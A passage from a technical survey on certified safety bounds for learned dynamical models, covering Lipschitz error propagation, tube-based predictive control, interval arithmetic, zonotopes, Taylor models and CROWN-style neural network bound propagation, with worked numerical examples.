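The bound never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$ when $L < 1$. When $L > 1$, reducing $\varepsilon$ with more data helps little. With $L = 1.1$, for example, halving $\varepsilon$ extends the horizon by only about seven steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many practical methods use only short model rollouts because errors compound in this way.

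If the constraint function $g$ changes by at most $L_g$ per unit of distance, then the certified bound on the violation, $\bar V$, is the largest value of $g(\hat x_k) + L_g e_k$ over the horizon, with each $e_k$ replaced by its error bound. Computing $\bar V$ takes one simulation and a little arithmetic, however many states the system has. Finding valid values of $\varepsilon$ and $L$ is the difficult part.

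If we instead add and subtract the state the true system would reach from $\hat x_k$, we get the same recursion with the true system's Lipschitz constant. This second derivation requires the error bound only along the predicted trajectory, which the verifier can compute in advance, but it also requires a Lipschitz constant for a system that isn't known exactly. If $\varepsilon$ holds everywhere, both derivations apply, and Asadi and colleagues state their theorem with the smaller of the two constants. Their theorem also covers random transitions, using distances between probability distributions instead of between states.

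In continuous time, $\varepsilon$ limits the error in the rate of change $\dot x$, and the recursion becomes $\dot e \le Le + \varepsilon$. Grönwall's inequality, which bounds any function satisfying such a condition by the solution of the corresponding equation, gives

$$e(t) \le e(0)\,e^{Lt} + \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right).$$

This form of the bound always grows, even for a stable system. The equation $\dot x = -x$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound grows like $e^t$ although any two trajectories converge. The Lipschitz constant measures how fast the rate of change varies with the state, but not whether this pushes trajectories together or apart. A one-sided constant, the smallest $\mu$ for which $(x-y)^\top(f(x)-f(y)) \le \mu\|x-y\|^2$ holds for all $x$ and $y$, can be negative when trajectories converge. It is $-1$ in this example and can replace $L$ in the formula.

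### Bringing the growth factor below one

Feedback is the most direct way to reduce $L$. In the model $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + u_k$, a deviation from the plan grows by 10% per step if the inputs are fixed in advance. If the controller also subtracts 0.2 times the deviation, the deviation shrinks by 10% per step, and the 50-step bound in the table falls from 11.6 to 0.1.

The bound reflects this benefit only if it is computed for the combined map of model and controller. Bounding the two separately and adding the results gives $1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3$, which is worse than no feedback, because taking absolute values discards the slopes' opposite signs. Prajapat and colleagues give the general estimate $L \le L_f(1 + L_\pi)$, where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the constants of the dynamics and the controller. This estimate is valid but never falls below $L_f$. Their guarantees depend exponentially on the planning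 horizon when $L$ exceeds one, and polynomially when a suitably weighted $L$ is below one.

Weighting matters because $L$ depends on how one measures distance. Asadi and colleagues show that their bound is tight for deterministic linear models. With a single state this is easy to see, since errors that all point the same way add up to exactly the bound. With several states, even a linear model can behave much better than its Lipschitz constant suggests. Consider

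$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In ordinary Euclidean distance, this matrix stretches some vectors by a factor of 1.53, and the 50-step bound is about three billion times $\varepsilon$. The true error never gets much above $100\varepsilon$, because a vector stretched in one step does not stay in the direction of greatest stretching. If the second state counts ten times as much in the distance, the constant drops from 1.53 to 0.951. An error of size $\varepsilon$ can then measure up to $10\varepsilon$, so the bound over any horizon is $10\varepsilon/(1-0.951)$, or about $206\varepsilon$, which is about twice the true value.

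A contraction metric extends this idea to nonlinear systems by letting the weights depend on the state. A matrix $M(x)$ assigns a small displacement $\delta$ the length $\sqrt{\delta^\top M(x)\delta}$, and the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them. If the controller makes all small displacements shrink at a rate $\lambda$, any two trajectories converge at that rate. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, train neural networks to represent the dynamics, the metric and, where necessary, the controller. With a model error of at most $d$, the distance $r$ between the planned and actual states satisfies

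$$\dot r \le -\lambda r + \sqrt{\bar m}\,d,$$

where $\bar m$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$ in the region and $\underline m$ is the smallest. In Euclidean terms the deviation settles below $\sqrt{\bar m/\underline m}\;d/\lambda$. The square root is the price of the change of distance, like the factor of ten in the matrix example.

A single $d$ for the whole region has to cover the large errors far from the training data. Chou and colleagues instead let the error limit increase with distance from the nearest data at a rate $\ell$, the Lipschitz constant of the model error. A larger deviation then allows a larger error, which reduces the contraction rate to

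$$\lambda - \ell\sqrt{\bar m/\underline m},$$

and reduces it further if the feedback pushes the inputs away from those in the data. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\bar m/\underline m = 4$ and the error on the planned path is $d_0$. Ignoring the effect on the inputs, the deviation settles below $2d_0$ when $\ell = 0$ and below $5d_0$ when $\ell = 0.3$. At $\ell = 0.5$ the rate is zero and no finite limit remains.

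When Chou and colleagues trained the dynamics model and the metric together to keep deviations small, the training generally converged to a valid metric for a highly inaccurate model. A small computed deviation is useful only if the model is accurate, so they fit the dynamics first and then kept them fixed while training the metric. They tested the method on a car, a quadrotor and a deformable object with 22 state dimensions. It planned safely where planners that ignored the deviation bound could become unsafe.

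### Tubes and tightened constraints

Predictive control plans a short sequence of inputs with the model, applies the first one and then plans again. Since the plan consists of predicted states, it has to leave room for the real ones. If the constraint is $a^\top x \le b$, the planner enforces

$$a^\top \hat x_k \le b - \|a\|\,e_k,$$

with $e_k$ replaced by its bound. The states within that distance of the plan form a tube, and the tightened constraint keeps the whole tube inside the permitted region. Feedback also uses part of the available input. A controller with gain matrix $K$ can add a correction of up to $\|K\|e_k$, so the planner tightens the input limits by that amount.

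The margin required for model error depends on the size of the permitted region. In a learned linear model the prediction error is $(A-\hat A)x + (B-\hat B)u$, so the same parameter error causes larger prediction errors at larger states and inputs. The safety filter of Farokhi and colleagues therefore uses a margin that grows in proportion to $d$, an upper limit on the combined radii of the state and input sets. Widening the constraints also raises the margin, so the planner gains less room than the widening adds. They reduce the margin by using the size of the current measured state instead of the largest permitted one. This works for the next step, but a planner doesn't yet have measurements for later steps.

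Two control frameworks compute the tube as part of the planning problem. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) makes the tube's size depend on the predicted trajectory, so the planner avoids highly uncertain areas, where the tube would be wide. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) adds unknown parameters that the controller re-estimates as it runs. It measures distance with an incremental Lyapunov function, which shrinks by a known factor at each step under suitable feedback. Choosing a ball for this function gives several earlier methods as special cases.

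*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses ellipsoids instead of balls, because a ball must be as wide in every direction as it is in the worst one. The dynamics are a known prior model plus an unknown part, which a Gaussian process learns from data. To advance an ellipsoid with centre $p$ and shape matrix $Q$ by one step, the method linearises the prior model around $p$. This turns the shape matrix into $HQH^\top$, where $H = A + BK$ includes the feedback.

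The method then bounds everything the linear model leaves out. In each coordinate, this is at most

$$\beta\sigma + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla}\,l^2 + L_u\,l,$$

where $l$ is the largest distance from the centre, counting the change in the input, to any point of the ellipsoid. The first term is the Gaussian process's error interval at the centre. The second covers the curvature of the prior model, with $L_\nabla$ the Lipschitz constant of its gradient, and the third covers changes in the unknown part, whose Lipschitz constant is $L_u$. Since $l$ grows with the ellipsoid, the third term raises the effective growth factor, and the second makes the growth accelerate.

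These limits form a box. The method encloses the box in an ellipsoid with shape matrix $Q_2$ and adds it to the first, with $Q_1 = HQH^\top$. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the method encloses it in one with shape matrix

$$Q_+ = (1 + c^{-1})\,Q_1 + (1 + c)\,Q_2, \qquad c = \sqrt{\operatorname{tr} Q_1 / \operatorname{tr} Q_2}.$$

The tightened constraint becomes $a^\top p + \sqrt{a^\top Q_+ a} \le b$, where $p$ now denotes the new centre. Each enclosure keeps the method sound but makes it more conservative. For example, an ellipsoid that contains a box in $n$ dimensions is $\sqrt n$ times as wide along each axis, a factor of 2.4 for six states. The third error term is also larger than necessary because the method treats the Gaussian process's prediction as constant around the centre. Koller and colleagues note that linearising the prediction would make the tubes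 less conservative.

Planning only a few steps ahead limits how much the error bounds grow. The last ellipsoid in each plan, which bounds the states the system could reach, must lie inside a region where a known backup controller keeps the system safe. If the planner finds no valid plan at the next step, the system follows the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup. Bounds over a few steps can therefore support a guarantee for the whole operation, provided that someone has already found the backup controller and its region.

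Simulations of a pendulum used horizons of one to five steps, starting from 25 measurements. Exploration was best with a horizon of four. At five, the uncertainty in the final state was so large that the controller became too cautious. The simulations also used $\beta = 2$ instead of the theoretical value, which can be conservative, so the theoretical probability of safety does not strictly apply to these runs.

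### The three lost steps in the running example

For the running example, take the midpoint model $\hat f(x) = 0.9x$ with its constant error limit of 0.075. The disturbance adds at most 0.1, so $\varepsilon = 0.175$. The prediction is $0.9^k$ and the error bound is $1.75(1 - 0.9^k)$. Together they give

$$|x_k| \le 1.75 - 0.75 \cdot 0.9^k.$$

This is 1.488 at step 10 and 1.515 at step 11, so the certificate stops three steps short of the true limit.

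The triangle inequality loses nothing here, since the worst disturbance and the worst slope push the state in the same direction. The whole loss comes from replacing $0.05|x_k|$ with 0.075. The bound charges the model at every step for the error it would make at the edge of the permitted region, although the state starts at 1 and takes many steps to get there. At step 10 the excess has reached 0.087. Keeping the error proportional to the state gives

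$$|x_{k+1}| \le (0.9 + 0.05)\,|x_k| + 0.1,$$

which is the recursion behind the exact worst case, so it recovers the three lost steps.

The same change appears in the general recursion of Prajapat and colleagues. If the error limit varies with the state and has Lipschitz constant $L_w$, the growth factor becomes $L + L_w$, while the constant part of the error falls. In the example, the growth factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but the bound is still tighter. Wang and colleagues also report that the safe set is significantly less conservative when the model error can depend on both the state and the control input.

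The constant bound is also limited to $|x| \le 1.5$, the region where 0.075 covers the model error. Up to step 10 the argument is sound, because each bound keeps the state in the region where the next one applies. From step 11 the state may leave that region, so later values of the formula are not guaranteed to bound the error. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) places the same condition on its ellipsoids, which must all lie inside the permitted region.

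A larger region widens the tube. When the limit rises from 1.5 to 3, the one-step error rises to 0.25, and the error bound approaches 2.5 instead of 1.75. The wider tube takes up half of the additional room.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

The slope of a linear model is visible in its parameters. For a neural network, the simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers, because the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. A ReLU unit never stretches a difference, so

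$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_m\|,$$

where each norm is the largest factor by which that layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Computing these norms is cheap even for large networks.

The product is often far too large because it is exact only when the vector each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one signal and leaves another unchanged, and the second layer does the opposite. The product is 4, but the network doubles each signal only once, so its constant is 2. Over ten steps, the error bound is about $350{,}000\varepsilon$ using 4 and $1{,}023\varepsilon$ using 2.

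A semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard solvers can handle, recovers the correct value in this case. Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by $\Delta$. Let $q = W_1\Delta$ be the difference before the ReLU units and $p$ the difference after them. Each unit has a slope between 0 and 1, so $p_i(q_i - p_i) \ge 0$. The program looks for the smallest $\rho$, with weights $t_i \ge 0$, such that

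$$\|W_2\,p\|^2 - \rho\|\Delta\|^2 + 2\sum_i t_i\,p_i(q_i - p_i) \le 0$$

for all $\Delta$ and $p$. Since the sum cannot be negative, the change in the output is at most $\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta\|$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. The matrix in this problem has a row for every input and every hidden unit, and the work of a general-purpose solver grows at least with the cube of that number. This soon becomes impractical for wide or deep networks.

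The semidefinite program still allows combinations of slopes that cannot occur. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ returns $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both the layer product and the semidefinite program give 2, because they allow both units to be active at once. On a region where $x$ is positive, the second unit is always off and the constant is 1. To bound a local Lipschitz constant, the verifier works out which units can be active on a given box of states and uses this to bound the network's slope there.

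Local constants are tighter but take more work, since the verifier must compute a new one for each region. Each region must also contain both the true and the predicted trajectory, so its size depends on the error bound that the constant is used to compute. The verifier can work forward one step at a time, using the bound for the current step to choose the region for the next.

An engineer can estimate $L$ more easily by measuring the slope between many pairs of points and taking the largest, but each measured slope is only a lower bound on $L$, just as each simulated violation is a lower bound on $V^*$. Suppose a model has slope 0.9 except on a thousandth of its input range, where the slope is 5. Checking the slope at 100 random points misses that stretch about 90% of the time. Even a small underestimate can make the error bound much too low. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, an estimate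 of 1.00 gives a bound of 0.5, but if $L$ is actually 1.05, the bound should be 2.1.

Chou and colleagues try to correct for this with extreme value theory. They draw many batches of points, record the largest slope in each batch and fit a Weibull distribution to these maxima. Their estimate is the upper end of the fitted distribution plus a margin, and it should exceed the true constant with a chosen probability. This relies on the maxima being close to their limiting distribution. A statistical test can reject a poor fit, but it cannot detect a steep region that no batch sampled. The method also requires several such constants, and the probabilities multiply, so five constants at 99% each give about 95% overall.

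Chou and colleagues chose sampling partly because the guaranteed methods scale poorly. They could not use those methods for the Lipschitz constant of the model error, because it depends on the real system, which has no weight matrices to inspect.

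## Propagating certified sets through a learned model

The error bounds so far describe the possible states as a ball around one predicted trajectory. A ball has a single radius, so it cannot represent cases where the position is uncertain but the speed is well known, or where two errors always have opposite signs. Set propagation keeps more of this information. It starts from a set containing every allowed initial state, applies the learned model to the whole set, and encloses the result in a new set of the same type. The certified bound is again the largest value of $g$ over the enclosures.

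### Interval arithmetic

The simplest enclosure is a box, with one interval for each state variable. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. The upper end of a weighted sum uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval.

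These rules are enough to propagate a box through a neural network one layer at a time. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) does this for a learned dynamical model and proves that the final box contains every possible next state. The calculation takes little more compute than running the network a few times.

The result can still be loose. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a small network with inputs $x_1 \in [-2,2]$ and $x_2 \in [-1,3]$:

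$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1 + 4x_2),$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4h_1 - 2h_2), \qquad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2), \qquad y = -2h_3 + h_4.$$

Interval arithmetic gives $h_1 \in [0,7]$, $h_2 \in [0,18]$, $h_3 \in [0,28]$, $h_4 \in [0,32]$ and $y \in [-56, 32]$. The true range of $y$ is about $[-33, 18.9]$. $y$ cannot reach −56 because that would require $h_3 = 28$ and $h_4 = 0$, and $h_3$ is 28 only if $h_1$ is 7, which makes $h_4$ at least 14.

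### Lost dependence and the wrapping effect

Rauh, Lahme and colleagues (2023), in *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches*, trace the looseness of interval methods to two effects, one of which is lost dependence. Interval arithmetic treats a variable that occurs twice as two unrelated variables, so $x - x$ with $x \in [0,1]$ becomes $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$ instead of 0. In the small network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each feed two later units.

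Lost dependence also explains why, in the earlier feedback example, bounding the model and the controller separately gave a growth factor of 1.3 instead of 0.9. Algebra can remove the repetition from a short formula, but not from a network with thousands of units.

The other effect, the wrapping effect, comes from the shape of the enclosure. If a system rotates the square $[-1,1] \times [-1,1]$ by 45 degrees at each step, the true set after one step is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides $\sqrt2$ times as long. The next step rotates this larger box, including corners the system can never reach, and encloses the result in another upright box. After ten steps the box's sides are $2^{10/2} = 32$ times too long, although the true set has kept its size.

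For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the factor by which each step widens the box as $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$. Shorter time steps can increase the total widening. A full turn makes the box 16 times as wide when taken in eight steps of 45 degrees, but about 480 times as wide in 360 steps of one degree.

The effect can make a stable system look unstable. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, considers a digital filter in which each new value is 1.8 times the last one minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a bounded input. Simulated values settle near 14. The interval for the same quantity is 117 wide after ten steps, about 320,000 wide after 20 and about $10^{33}$ wide after 100. For a linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + b$, the widths follow

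$$\text{width}_{k+1} = |A|\,\text{width}_k + \text{width}(b),$$

where $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$. The filter's matrix has a largest eigenvalue of size 0.949, so the true differences shrink, but for $|A|$ the figure is 2.208.

When the matrix is known, one remedy is to compute $A^k$ and apply it to the initial box in a single operation. Revol also tests Lohner's method, which turns the axes of the box at each step to follow the set. In theory it gives much better long-run bounds, but it requires a matrix factorisation at every step, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of states. Rauh and colleagues note that no general remedy exists when the dynamics are nonlinear or the matrix itself is uncertain.

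### Why boxes are enough for the running example

If no entry of $A$ is negative, $|A|$ equals $A$ and re-boxing adds nothing to the range of any single state. Such a system is monotone, meaning that raising a state now never lowers any state later. The running example has this property because $a$ is always positive. Interval arithmetic computes the upper end of the state as

$$u_{k+1} = 0.95\,u_k + 0.1, \qquad u_0 = 1,$$

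which is the recursion behind the exact worst case, so the method proves safety for all 13 safe steps. The error bound with a constant limit stopped at 10.

This bound is exact because one real trajectory attains the maximum at every step, even though interval arithmetic maximises each step separately. The next state increases with $x_k$ and $w_k$, and also with $a$ as long as $x_k$ is positive, so $a = 0.95$ and $w_k = 0.1$ is the worst choice at every step.

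The lower end is not exact, because interval arithmetic lets $a$ change between steps. A small $a$ lowers a positive state fastest, but a large $a$ keeps a negative state lower. Interval arithmetic therefore uses $a = 0.85$ for six steps and $0.95$ afterwards, which gives a lower bound of −0.630 after 13 steps. With any fixed $a$, the state stays above about −0.492. The looser bound is harmless only because the constraint allows states down to −1.5.

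Under a test given by Rauh and colleagues, a continuous-time system is monotone if raising one state never reduces the rate of change of another. *TIRA* (2019), a toolbox for interval reachability, also covers mixed monotonicity, which allows a system to increase in some variables and decrease in others. Some of its methods return the tightest possible box. However, few learned networks are monotone, because training normally produces weights of both signs.

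### Zonotopes

A zonotope replaces the box with a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$ called generators:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\, g_i \;:\; \alpha_i \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

A box is a zonotope whose generators lie along the axes. Applying a matrix $A$ multiplies the centre and every generator by $A$. The result is exact, so the rotating square remains a square of the same size for any number of steps. If two coordinates depend on the same factor $\alpha_i$, the zonotope preserves that dependence. The largest value of a linear constraint function $a^\top x - b$ over the zonotope is $a^\top c - b + \sum_i |a^\top g_i|$.

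Disturbances lengthen the list of generators. A system with six states and a separate disturbance on each gains six generators per step, so if it starts with six, it has 306 after 50 steps. Programs keep the list short by replacing several generators with a box that encloses their sum. *RAZeR* (2026), which studies how to choose the reduction, notes that repeated boxing brings back the wrapping effect.

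A ReLU unit bends the set, and the result is generally no longer a zonotope. Suppose the unit's input $x$ lies in $[-1,2]$. The straight line through the two ends of the graph is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1).$$

This upper line is exact at −1 and at 2, and its largest error is $2/3$, at $x = 0$. The parallel line $\tfrac23 x$ lies below the graph, so the output is within $\tfrac13$ of $\tfrac23 x + \tfrac13$. The zonotope method multiplies that coordinate of every generator by $\tfrac23$, shifts the centre and adds a new generator of length $\tfrac13$. This keeps the linear link between the unit's input and output but loses the error's dependence on the input, because the new generator's factor can take any value in $[-1,1]$.

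As an exact alternative, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some factors can take only two values and so represent the two branches of a ReLU unit. The set's description grows in proportion to the number of units whose input can have either sign. To limit this growth, the method can treat a chosen number of these units exactly and relax the others.

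### Taylor models

Zonotopes depend linearly on their factors, so all curvature ends up in the error terms. A Taylor model keeps some of the curvature by writing the state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for everything else. Take $x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5x_k^2$ with $x_0 = s \in [-0.5, 0.5]$. After two steps,

$$x_2 = s - s^2 + 0.5s^3 - 0.125s^4.$$

A Taylor model of degree two keeps $s - s^2$ and encloses the last two terms in the interval $[-0.071, 0.063]$. For functions such as sine or tanh, the method first replaces the function with a Taylor polynomial and adds a proven bound on the truncation error to the interval.

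The polynomial preserves how the current state depends on the initial one, including curvature and repeated variables. The interval preserves none of this dependence, so both sources of looseness return as the interval grows. The polynomial can also become large. At degree four, it has up to 210 coefficients per state with six uncertain variables and 1,820 with twelve. Rauh and colleagues consider zonotopes and ellipsoids a good compromise for bounds that a controller has to compute while the machine runs.

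Raising the degree of a polynomial approximation does not always make it more accurate. Nearly all current tools for nonlinear dynamics rely on Taylor expansions, according to *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). A Taylor expansion is most accurate near its centre, but a certified set needs a polynomial that is accurate throughout the set. The expansion converges only within the distance from its centre to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. If the set extends beyond that distance, each additional degree increases the error.

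The limit can be narrow for a neural network. The function $\tanh(10x)$ is smooth on the real line but becomes infinite at an imaginary point only $\pi/20 \approx 0.157$ from zero. Xie and Alanwar propose fitting Chebyshev polynomials to the whole interval instead. For $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1,1]$ at degree ten, their enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range, while the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide. When the dynamics are already polynomial, the two methods give identical results. Neither method improves on straight lines at the kink of a ReLU unit as it does for smooth functions, because the unit has no derivative there.

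### Linear relaxation and CROWN

A linear relaxation encloses each nonlinear unit between two linear functions, which need not be parallel. For a ReLU unit on $[-1,2]$, the upper line is $\tfrac23(x+1)$, and the lower line can be $\alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN combines these lines into one linear bound on the whole network. As Li and colleagues describe, it works backwards from the output. At each unit, it uses the upper or lower line depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient.

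The network of Marzari and colleagues illustrates the steps. CROWN first needs a range for the input of every ReLU unit. Interval arithmetic gives $[-5,7]$ for $h_1$, $[-10,18]$ for $h_2$, $[-36,28]$ for $h_3$ and $[0,32]$ for $h_4$. The input of $h_4$ is never negative, so $h_4 = 2h_1 + h_2$ exactly.

To bound $y = -2h_3 + h_4$ from below, $h_3$ needs its upper line because its coefficient is negative. That line is $\tfrac{28}{64}(4h_1 - 2h_2 + 36)$, and substituting it gives

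$$y \ge -0.875\,(4h_1 - 2h_2) - 31.5 + 2h_1 + h_2 = -1.5h_1 + 2.75h_2 - 31.5.$$

The two paths from $h_1$ to the output contribute coefficients of −3.5 and +2. CROWN adds these before computing any bounds, which recovers the dependence that interval arithmetic lost.

Next, $h_1$ has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line, $\tfrac{7}{12}(2x_1 + x_2 + 5)$. For $h_2$, the simplest lower line is zero. This leaves a bound in terms of the inputs alone:

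$$y \ge -1.75x_1 - 0.875x_2 - 35.875.$$

A linear function on a box reaches its minimum at the corner where each variable with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit and each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit. Here that corner is $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$, which gives a lower bound of −42. The same procedure gives an upper bound of 24.3.

| Method | Lower bound on $y$ | Upper bound on $y$ |
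|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN with lower slopes of zero | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

The rest of the gap comes from the relaxed units. CROWN lets them all have their largest errors at once, even if no single input causes them all.

Changing the free slope of the lower line for $h_2$ from 0 to $0.08$ raises the lower bound from −42 to −40.7. The extension α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes an implementation that keeps separate slopes for the upper and lower bounds. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the bound is sound whenever the search stops. LeCates and Wu add that their guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to floating-point rounding.

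The tightness of the bound depends on the input ranges as much as on the slopes. For a ReLU unit on $[\ell, u]$ with $\ell < 0 < u$, the upper line exceeds the ReLU by up to $-u\ell/(u-\ell)$, and halving both $\ell$ and $u$ halves this error. Luna therefore runs a separate backward pass for each hidden layer that contains units whose inputs could have either sign, and replaces the interval ranges with tighter ones. Skipping these passes saves time but loosens the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, a verifier can split the region and bound each part separately.

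### Stepwise and symbolic propagation

A bound on one step of the model can be extended to many steps by stepwise or symbolic propagation. Stepwise propagation encloses the next state in a box and uses that box as the input set for the following step. Symbolic propagation treats $N$ steps as one deep network with $N$ copies of the model and carries the linear bounds back to the initial state. For the rotating square, stepwise boxes are 32 times too wide after ten steps, while symbolic propagation recovers the exact range of each coordinate because the coefficients combine into those of $A^{10}$.

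*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) attributes the difference to correlations between coordinates and between time steps, which symbolic propagation preserves and a stepwise box discards. But symbolic bounds still need an input range for every nonlinear unit in every copy of the model. The paper obtains these ranges from a stepwise pass, so very loose boxes also loosen the symbolic bound.

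Symbolic propagation also takes a lot of computation over long horizons. Bounding each of 52 steps from the initial state requires backward passes through 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 52 copies of the model, or 1,378 in total, compared with 52 for stepwise propagation. *OVERT* (2021) compromises between the two methods by re-boxing only at chosen steps, such as 5, 15 and 20.

Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, use the constraint to choose those times. Their algorithm, CARV, propagates boxes stepwise until one overlaps an obstacle, since a loose box in open space needs no correction. It then recomputes the overlapping box symbolically from an earlier one, at most a set number of steps back. They tested CARV on two systems, each controlled by a small neural network. One has position and velocity as its states, and the other is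 a wheeled robot that has to steer between two round obstacles.

| Method | Position and velocity, 30 steps | Wheeled robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, initial set split into parts | Proved in 20.8 s | Proved in 540 s |
| Fully symbolic | Proved in 29.4 s | Ran out of memory |
| Symbolic with re-boxing on a fixed schedule | Not proved, 1.8 s | Not proved, 9.7 s |
| CARV | Proved in 3.1 s | Proved in 9.3 s |

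Splitting worked for the robot only after Rober and How divided its initial set into 648 parts, a number they found by trial and error. On the robot, the fixed schedule took about as long as CARV but tightened the wrong steps. CARV's advantage should be smaller when the system stays close to a constraint throughout, since most boxes would then need a symbolic calculation.

The choice of set also affects longer problems. Akinwande and colleagues compared their tool, which reports boxes, with CORA, which uses zonotopes, on standard benchmarks with neural network controllers. CORA was faster on two navigation tasks and on a unicycle, where it took 13 seconds and their tool took 79. They attribute CORA's speed advantage to the wrapping effect, because the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. Their tool completed a twelve-state airplane model in 15 seconds and a six-state attitude controller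 in 3.5 seconds, but CORA produced no usable result on either.

In both studies, the equations of motion were known and only the controller was a neural network. A learned dynamical model adds a second network to every step, so each symbolic pass is longer and the verifier has to relax more units.

### Carrying a fixed parameter

Stepwise propagation also loses the information that a parameter stays constant, which is why the range kept widening in the earlier example $x_{k+1} = \theta - x_k$. Symbolic propagation from $x_0 = 0$ avoids this widening because it gives $x_1 = \theta$ and $x_2 = \theta - \theta = 0$.

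To keep this information, a verifier can add $\theta$ to the state with the rule $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k$, or treat it as an extra input that feeds every copy of the model. Enlarging the state helps only if the enclosure preserves the dependence between $x$ and $\theta$, as zonotopes, Taylor models and symbolic linear bounds can. A box around $(x, \theta)$ loses this dependence because it again allows every $\theta$ with every $x$.

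When the parameter multiplies the state, the product needs a relaxation of its own. Li and colleagues use McCormick envelopes, which bound a product by linear functions. One of the upper bounds, for $\theta \in [\ell_\theta, u_\theta]$ and $x \in [\ell_x, u_x]$, is

$$\theta x \le u_x\theta + \ell_\theta x - \ell_\theta u_x.$$

The bound's error is $(\theta - \ell_\theta)(u_x - x)$, which is at most the product of the two widths. The error is zero when $\theta$ and $x$ are both at their upper ends, so in the running example, where $\theta$ is $a$, symbolic propagation with this bound also proves all 13 steps.

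Polynomial zonotopes avoid relaxing the product because they extend zonotopes by allowing a generator to be multiplied by powers and products of the factors, such as $\alpha_1\alpha_2^3$. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives each factor an identifier. If the same identifier appears in the parameter and in the state, the method multiplies the factors as one variable. If the parameter can change between steps, the method assigns a new identifier at each step to treat the parameter's values at different steps as independent.

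Keeping the products makes the set's description grow. Multiplying a set with $h$ generators by a matrix with $w$ uncertain factors produces $h + w + wh$ generators, before merging those with identical powers. In the running example, 13 steps lead to 104 generators even after merging. In return, the set remains a formula in the original uncertainties. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) uses this to extract the reachable set for a smaller initial set by substitution, without repeating the propagation. If the parameter is one of the carried factors, the same substitution can tighten a bound after new data narrow $\Theta$.

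Methods that work directly from data differ on whether they keep this link. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) represents all polynomial models consistent with the measurements as a constrained polynomial zonotope and propagates states through that set. More commonly, methods introduce the model uncertainty again at each step. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2026) shows that, as a side effect, the computed set at a given time depends on how many steps the method took to get there.

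Carrying the parameters is practical for a physical formula with a few unknown coefficients. For a neural network, it adds one dimension for every uncertain weight. The small residual model in Li and colleagues' example has one state but 321 weights and biases, so the enlarged system has 322 dimensions. A Taylor model of degree two would then have up to 52,326 coefficients for each output. Nearly every weight also multiplies an uncertain quantity, so even the linear layers need product relaxations.

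An ensemble is much easier to handle because the verifier can bound each network separately. With five candidate networks, it computes five bounds and takes the largest, which keeps $\theta$ fixed without adding dimensions. If the weights can vary continuously, the usual fallback is to treat the one-step model error as a disturbance that is bounded by $\varepsilon$ and can change at every step. This keeps the dimension low, but again allows error sequences that no single set of weights could produce.

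## Expected-case and probabilistic bounds

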